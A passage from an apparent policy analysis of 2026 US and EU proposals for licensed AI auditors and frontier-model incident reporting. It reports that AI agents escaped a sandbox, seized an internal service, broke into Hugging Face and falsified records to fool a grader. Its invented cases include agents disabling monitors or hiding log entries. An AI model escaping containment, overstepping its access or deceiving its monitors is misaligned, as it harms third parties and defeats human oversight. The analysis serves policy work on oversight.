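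The rule on inadequately protected models gives auditors a strong reason to report problems. It also gives them a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, so that they can show they warned the developer. Officials might then struggle to find an urgent recommendation among dozens of defensive ones. They could also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if only two or three IVOs were able to do the work.

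The bill controls IVOs mainly through licences, because its section on verification sets fines for developers but not for auditors. People harmed in a catastrophe could rarely sue an IVO either, because they would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. This protects honest firms from ruinous claims over a disaster they failed to foresee, but it would also protect firms that were merely careless.

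Developers would still choose and pay their IVO, so the bill keeps the arrangement that made auditors lenient in Gujarat. But it removes one opportunity for developers to pressure the IVO, by requiring the IVO to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, which could serve as a back-check if a different IVO did it.

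The invented example regulator has not yet counted the staff time that licensing would take. If eight firms apply in the first year and each plan takes 15 staff-weeks to examine, licensing would take 120 staff-weeks, or about 7 percent of the office's 1,760. Five very large developers would produce ten IVO reports a year, which would take only 20 staff-weeks to read at two staff-weeks each.

### What follows a bad finding

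An IVO's report starts a series of deadlines. The table assumes that everyone takes the maximum time allowed.

| Days after the report | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | The developer sends the findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

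If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report, so the finding could be corrected before the next report is due.

A bad report does not by itself stop a model. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. The bill lists no fine for a developer that responds on time but declines to fix the problem, though the Under Secretary must specify in rules when corrective action is mandatory.

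An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Breaking an order could cost the developer $10 million a day. The developer can ask for a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the order.

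The first report could take about two years to arrive after the law passed, even if licensing took no time. That allows 180 days for the rules, a year for very large developers to hire an IVO, and six more months for the report. The year would start on the day the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the duty to hire one would never begin.

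### Rival proposals in Congress

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, but the update leaves stronger state laws in place. The update also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

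Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Private firms called IVOs would evaluate the models, and officials would base their decisions on that evidence, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

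The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. The bill would also introduce civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

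Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft is weaker than the company's earlier proposal. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Without licences, a developer could hire any evaluator it liked, and officials could not punish an evaluator that hid a fault by revoking its licence. However, developers could hire METR or a similar group at once instead of waiting for officials to write rules.

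| Proposal | Who examines developers | How the government could stop a dangerous model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed IVOs, plus unlicensed compliance auditors | Emergency order for up to 45 or 90 days | Overrides those on audits |
| FRONTIER Act, November update | IVOs | Power to block dangerous models | Keeps them |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Refuse approval before release | Keeps them |
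| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Block release, or issue an emergency order | Keeps them |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | Convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

None of these proposals is law. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them, because bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, which should help Trahan and Schiff, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

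### Outside evaluators in the EU

The EU has no licences for AI auditors. Its main rules on auditors are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk agree to have independent outside evaluators test the models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, technical skill and good information security. Developers must give them enough access, information and time. After release, the developer gives some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

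The code allows two main exceptions to outside testing. A developer can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, for instance after a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but the shortage then weakens the rule. Developers also have little reason to help new evaluators get started if they can release models without them.

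The developer selects the evaluators under the code, but the Commission selects any experts the AI Office appoints under Article 92 of the AI Act. Those experts must be independent of every provider of general-purpose models. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and must give the developer its reasons when it asks for access.

The Commission's experts therefore don't depend on the developer for their next contract, which removes most of the conflict of interest. But the office can call them in only when a developer's documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk, so they can't replace routine audits. The two systems could support each other if the office sometimes had its experts repeat tests that a developer's evaluators had run.

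### The White House's 31 December deadline

In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, have agreed to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026. This is a voluntary pledge, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), although Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force "set" the deadline, which might suggest a legal order.

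In September, the companies signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. They agreed on the dates at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, and the White House published them on X that evening. Semafor calls the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has had a formal charter since October, but a charter for officials does not create duties for private companies. The deadline therefore has no basis in a statute or regulation, so a company that missed it would break no law specific to AI.

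The pledge lets each company choose its auditor and sets no date by which the audit must end. An existing contract might satisfy the pledge, in which case Anthropic could cite its work with METR. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for safety controls in place, a month after their auditors are due to start, so an auditor hired in December could spend its first weeks without a final standard to check against.

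The pledge may still do some good. Six very rich companies looking for auditors in the same month will encourage consulting firms and nonprofits to enter the field. The White House could also embarrass a company that broke its pledge, and might put pressure on it in other ways, since the government buys AI services and has already delayed the release of one model. But that pressure depends on the administration's interest in the subject, which could fade long before the auditors finish their work. The pledge also doesn't cover developers that never signed it, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

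### Should audits be compulsory?

In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and called for mandatory, independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition accused developers of not having been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. An auditor with a legal right to a developer's records could look for such incidents, while one working at the developer's invitation might never learn that the records exist.

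Requiring audits also makes existing laws easier to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that without outside verification, California would enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. State officials can't prosecute a company for a broken promise that nobody outside it has noticed. The requirement also protects careful developers from competitors that would save time by skipping the audit.

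Audit fees are a weak objection to these bills because they would be small relative to what the covered companies spend on AI. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for large developers spends $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. An audit at the second of the four assurance levels starts at about $1 million, or 0.3 percent of that annual spending. A developer at the threshold for very large companies spends about $3.3 billion a year, so two such audits would take 0.06 percent of its annual spending. Start-ups below the $1 billion threshold would need no audit, so the bill would hardly keep new developers out of the market. A delayed release or weeks of lost work by senior engineers could cost far more than the fee.

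The barrier to entry is more serious for auditors. A small research group may find it hard to write a licensing plan that covers every catastrophic risk, while a large consulting firm can assign a department to it. If the rules reward paperwork, firms that are good at applying could push out better testers. The July FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work as long as it stays fully responsible, so a group that only studies biological risks could still take part. The Act would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how independent they are and what keeps others out.

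Some industry critics object to what auditors would see. The Washington Examiner quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. The concern about secrets is fair because attackers have already targeted METR. The July text lets developers restrict note-taking and copying in compliance audits and set reasonable security rules for IVOs.

A different criticism is that audits come too late. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act as a step forward but wants companies to keep records as events happen. Otherwise, an auditor who asks in June why managers approved a model in February will have to rely on their memories or a memo written for the auditor. Such a rule would cost little, and a legislature could adopt it years before there were enough auditors to read the records.

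Developers increasingly support some form of required assessment. When Newsom signed the California bills, OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, according to CIO Dive. Schiff wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". They may well be worried about the technology, but they also have commercial reasons. One federal audit is cheaper than several state ones, and a favourable report from a licensed auditor would help in court and with customers. Companies that already work with outside evaluators would also have less to change than their competitors.

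OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for outside examination is most useful for finding out what a developer would accept. Both have proposed that outsiders examine their models, but neither OpenAI's plan for federal testing nor Anthropic's draft would let a bad result automatically block a release.

The shortage of auditors is the best argument against requiring full audits immediately. If a law gave every developer six months to hire an auditor, the few good groups would be overbooked and the rest of the work would go to firms that had never tested a frontier model. California's 2025 plan to wait until 2030 avoided that problem, but four years is a long time in this field. A legislature could start by requiring yearly compliance audits of the five or so largest developers, since these audits rely more on reading records than on inventing tests. As qualified auditors become available, it could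 add assessments of whether the safeguards are adequate.

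## What developers must report, and when

An auditor may visit once or twice a year, but a model can escape its test environment at any time. Incident reports can alert governments to such events between visits. Each law has to specify which events developers must report, how soon they must report them, what the report must contain, who receives it, who else may read it, and what happens to a developer that fails to report.

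Two such duties already apply to frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to models released on or after 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

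Article 55(1)(c) only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in the last column below come from the EU's Code of Practice, which binds the developers that signed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
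| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same | Same | Seven items at first, nine in the final report |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
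| Open to public-records requests | No | No | No | Confidentiality rules apply |
| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three states use the same definition, which first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A critical safety incident is any of these:

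1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

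*Catastrophic risk* means much the same here as in the FRONTIER Act. It is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a chemical weapon and killed 30 people, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized.

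Developers must report theft of weights, catastrophe and loss of control only when actual harm has occurred. If a model ran for a week on servers that its developer couldn't find, the developer would have nothing to report unless someone got hurt. Financial damage alone doesn't make theft or loss of control reportable, so an escaped agent that wiped a hospital's billing records without injuring a patient would fall outside both categories.

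Deception is the only category that requires no harm, but developers must report it only if a model deceives its developer and does so in a way that shows a catastrophe has become more likely. A developer would not have to report an agent that edits its activity log to hide that it used a forbidden tool to finish a spreadsheet, because that hardly shows a catastrophe has become more likely. An agent that openly uses a forgotten administrator password to reach the internet could be much more dangerous, but its developer would not have to report it either, because the agent has deceived nobody.

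Both conditions are also hard to judge. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that deception is notoriously difficult to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. They expect the condition about catastrophic risk to be the hardest to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's skills increases what it could do if it misbehaved. The developer makes these judgments itself, and officials don't see the cases it decides not to report.

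The EU's threshold is lower in most respects. Under the AI Act, a *serious incident* is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and under the Code, harm to health includes mental harm. A signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause.

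### When the clock starts

Suppose engineers conclude at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model has deceived them in a way that meets both conditions. The developer must tell New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, but has until 16 March to tell California.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident but does not define how certain they have to be. A company could spend a month investigating whether catastrophic risk had increased "materially" and argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) leaves less room for this because its 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) uses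 that starting point "or" the moment when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow developer might claim the later one.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. The deadline for a death is probably longer than for a breach or disruption because a break-in or a power failure can spread while officials wait, whereas it may take days to find out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

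In the EU, the developer also follows its first report with updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the US states, a developer that learns more "may" amend its report, so regulators could be left with only a hurried first account.

### Three sentences or nine items

A developer could satisfy the state laws with a report as short as this: "On 1 March, an agent that our staff use for research altered its log to hide a connection to an outside server. We stopped it that day. We are reporting this because the agent deceived us and could have copied itself elsewhere." An official who read this would not know which model was involved, how long the agent had acted unnoticed or whether something similar had happened before.

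Arnold and Llerena list other details officials would need in order to judge how worrying an incident is. These include how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, which safeguards the developer had turned off, and how quickly the developer warned those affected. SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to demand these details.

EU reports must contain much more. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any actions the developer recommends to the authorities. The final report adds any related patterns the developer has noticed since release and an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. If the developer doesn't know something yet, it must say so. It must keep its records for at least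 five years.

The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has made clear that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. The firm doubts whether this will hold in practice, and notes that the form has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the final one.

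### Who may read the reports

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's reason is that disclosing details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials in California and Illinois may pass a report on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. New York lets its office decide how much weight to give these risks.

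The public gets an annual summary without company names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With only about five leading developers, almost any detail could reveal which company was involved, so the summaries may be vague. The state reporting rules don't require a developer whose model has attacked a business to warn that business, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

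The EU has confidentiality rules too. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share information with governments outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. They think the United States should arrange such an agreement, because the AI Office may soon have information that matters to American security.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This gets the warning to people who can act on it, but the office that tracks AI incidents may hear about it days later.

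### The price of silence

Every frontier developer has to report in the three states, but only large ones can be fined for failing to. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million, or 3 percent of its revenue.

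If a developer thought an unreported incident had a one-in-five chance of being discovered, a $1 million fine would cost it $200,000 on average. That is less than the price of a basic audit, and probably much less than a large customer is worth. Companies may still report because they want to obey the law or fear a scandal, but the fine gives them little additional reason to.

Much therefore depends on whether other people report problems. Members of the public can report incidents in all three states. California also forbids developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's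 act has no section on whistleblowers.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the agency about in writing. Cal OES accepts them through the same online portal as incident reports.

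This channel could give officials an early warning about a model the public has never heard of. For instance, a developer might find that an unreleased model can disable the software that monitors it, and report this months before any release. But Cal OES receives only a summary written by the developer, and SB 53 sets no minimum for what an assessment must cover.

Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule gives companies a reason to assess risks less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 partly guards against that by requiring large developers to publish how they assess internal risks and to follow what they publish, although a company can still promise very little.

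Cal OES must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets the agency forward incident reports to other parts of government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. If a summary showed that a model had learned to attack power stations, the agency would have no clear authority under SB 53 to send it to the federal officials who protect those stations. Illinois's law has the same gap. New York's law lets its office pass summaries to other government bodies. It also requires developers to get the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule.

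### How the triggers became narrower

California and New York both considered wider definitions. While SB 53 was still a bill, the California Legislature narrowed some types of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". The reporting section had not changed by May 2026.

New York's legislature passed a bill with a broader reporting trigger in 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. An event counted even if it caused no harm, as long as it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

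The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 bill that amended the act, replaced this definition with California's. It also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, so a first violation can now cost $1 million and each later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Having a single definition for all three states saves developers legal work, but they no longer have to tell New York about a stolen model until someone has used it to hurt people.

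Federal proposals return toward the wider approach. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given developers 15 days to report an incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's definition of an incident included events that caused no harm but left out deception of the developer.

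The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report deception, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control, the last two even if no one is injured. Developers would report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and could be fined up to $1 million for each day they failed to do so. The bill summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives no deadline for the reports.

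### Three invented cases

If a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model and nobody has used them a week later, no state law requires a report, though the FRONTIER Act would cover the theft. Nobody has died or been injured, which would trigger a report under the state laws. Those laws also count intangible property, and the weights may be worth more than $1 billion, but a catastrophic risk has to involve something the model itself did, and here a human copied the file.

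The EU's position is less clear. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the copying of model weights. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail. A developer might therefore argue that a theft without further harm is not a serious incident, though a cautious signatory would still report it within five days. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents didn't settle the question because it did not address Article 55(1)(c), according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

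In the second case, testers discover before release that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so neither the state laws nor the EU rules treat the discovery as an incident. Officials might still learn about it in other ways. If a large developer releases the model, the state laws require it to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release (from 2028 in Illinois). If the developer only uses the model internally, the finding may appear in a confidential summary. Under the Code, the AI Office can ask for a detailed account of the tests and their results. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, which would probably include this one.

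The third case is a near miss in internal use. A research agent switches off the program that monitors it and starts copying files to an outside server. An engineer happens to notice and stops it within minutes, before anything leaves the company. The state laws require a report only if the agent used deception and the event showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent switched off the monitor openly, the developer does not have to report the incident.

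The Code defines a *near miss* as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers have to report a near miss only as part of their report on a later serious incident, and only if the two seem connected. The FRONTIER Act would cover this case if a few minutes without effective monitoring counted as "loss of control".

| Invented case | California, New York, Illinois | EU | FRONTIER Act, July |
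|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model, no harm yet | No | Yes under the Code, unclear under the Act | Yes |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Not as an incident | Not as an incident | Probably, as a catastrophic risk |
| Near miss in internal use | Only with deception and increased catastrophic risk | No | If it counts as loss of control |

### Harm, surprise or a failed safeguard

A trigger based on harm has some advantages. A death is easier to recognise than a change in risk, reports of serious harm should be few, and a developer can't hide a death by cancelling its own tests.

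But reports about harm come too late to prevent it. Arnold and Llerena add that if developers only have to report mass deaths or enormous damage, governments will learn little they don't already know. This is slightly overstated, since the victims of a cyberattack may not realise that an AI model carried it out. Arnold and Llerena also argue, more convincingly, that officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but the state laws require a report only once the developer has established both.

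Arnold and Llerena would have developers report what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This includes unexpected events, signs of advanced skill in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would report theft of a model and loss of control even if they cause no harm. Arnold and Llerena think it is reasonable to require reports on a wide range of events as long as the reports are short, and would require more burdensome disclosures only for a narrow range.

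One objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could review. METR found that agents routinely overstep their limits on hard tasks. If a developer ran ten million agent sessions a month and an agent got around a restriction in one of every 10,000, the developer would have 1,000 failures to report each month. Most would be trivial, and officials could easily miss the serious ones.

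Broad reporting triggers could also discourage developers from looking for problems. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more failures than one that barely checks, so its reports will make it look worse. Surprise is an especially awkward trigger, because a developer that expects its agents to misbehave can say that nothing they do surprises it. Failed safeguards are easier to verify, for example by checking whether an agent reached a forbidden server, but a developer with few safeguards would have few failures to report.

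Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by doing poor ones. They would let companies combine some reports, remove names, and put less urgent events into periodic reports. They also want officials to have the power to change the list of reportable events, so that developers could stop reporting a kind of failure once everyone understood it.

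A law could require developers to quickly report a few clearly defined events, such as theft of model weights, an agent entering an outside system without permission, or an agent disabling its monitoring. Developers could identify these events without judging intentions or catastrophic risk, and the events should be rare enough for a small office to read every report. Developers could report minor failures as quarterly totals, along with the number of sessions they had checked, so that officials could see whether a low total meant good safeguards or little monitoring.

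### The cyber reporting law of 2022

Reporting requirements can be delayed for years when Congress leaves the definition of a reportable incident for later. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies in fields such as energy and health care 72 hours to report significant cyberattacks to CISA, but the duty begins only after CISA has written a final rule on who must report and what counts. Khan points out that in June 2026, four years after Congress passed the law, the definition still wasn't settled. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, which uses the term "critical safety incident" without clearly defining it.

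The states avoided that delay by putting a definition in the statute, but that makes the definition hard to correct. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to several of SB 53's definitions, including "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident". The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, auditors' licences and which changes to a model or framework count as significant, but none would define "loss of control".

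A legislature could avoid both problems by listing a few specific events in the law itself, setting a fixed date for reporting to begin, and letting the regulator add or remove other events by rule. Developers would then have to report a stolen model from that date, even if officials took another four years to define loss of control.

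## What the incidents of 2026 showed about reporting and outside investigation

The reporting laws had their first serious test in July 2026, less than seven months after California's took effect. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No law clearly required OpenAI to report this, but the company disclosed it and let three outside researchers examine some of the evidence. As a result, the public has an almost day-by-day account of what happened.

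### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the report's main findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm, and no public body had checked OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
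| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
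| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another internal alert leads OpenAI's staff to investigate a hacking test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that the incident did not have to be reported |
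| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in a week before OpenAI understood it. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but it did not name the company behind the agent. The two companies traced the attack to OpenAI by comparing evidence. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it knew the attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

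OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before the break-in, the first of which came 55 days before the company understood what had happened. On 5 July they acted quickly but treated the problem as a software flaw. They repaired the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that agents were working together, or why that mattered. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

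OpenAI has since expanded the software that reads its models' written reasoning, and calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters doubts that such monitoring is as useful as it looks in hindsight. Finding a suspicious passage in a case you already know about is much easier than finding one among millions of runs without overwhelming staff with false alarms.

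The alert of 27 June supports a different worry, because the monitoring worked but the people who looked at the result let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for its staff may therefore matter more than the new software. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

An earlier report to a government might also have helped. If a law had required developers to report within 72 hours when agents took control of an internal system without permission, OpenAI's report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. An official who read it might have asked whether the tests had restarted and what had changed. But three days is very little time for a small office to react, and OpenAI's own engineers believed they had fixed the problem.

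Officials mostly found out when the public did. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities but did not say when, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later announced an investigation. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

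### Why California did not count it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Three of the law's four triggers clearly did not apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the fourth applied. It requires developers to report certain cases of a model deceiving them, and KQED left it out when describing the law.

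First, the agents would have to have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could argue it either way. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but they might simply have used every means available, and no public evidence showed that they had tried to hide it. The outside researchers' report in August supplied some of the missing evidence. Agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records in at least 7 percent of the cases examined, and they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's.

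The agents falsified records mainly to fool a grading program that they wrongly believed would read them. They rarely showed signs of trying to hide from people. OpenAI could argue that a grading program is neither a control nor a monitor, and the state could answer that the program acted on OpenAI's behalf and that the security checks were controls by any definition.

The law also excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to cover OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

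The last condition is that the incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's own report supports the case for this by calling the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". But the incident injured nobody and cost relatively little, and the theft of code at one company is far less serious than 50 deaths.

Snow's answer was defensible on the facts available at the time, but it looks weaker after the August report, which appeared 16 days later. Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to hand over the report's evidence earlier, because SB 53 doesn't give it that power.

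A report under SB 53 would have added little to the 37 pages OpenAI published, because it needs only a date, a reason and a short description. By the end of August, the company had voluntarily answered many of the questions Arnold and Llerena raised in July, such as whether similar events had happened before and how quickly it had warned the victim. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, and found its report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face had released on 29 July.

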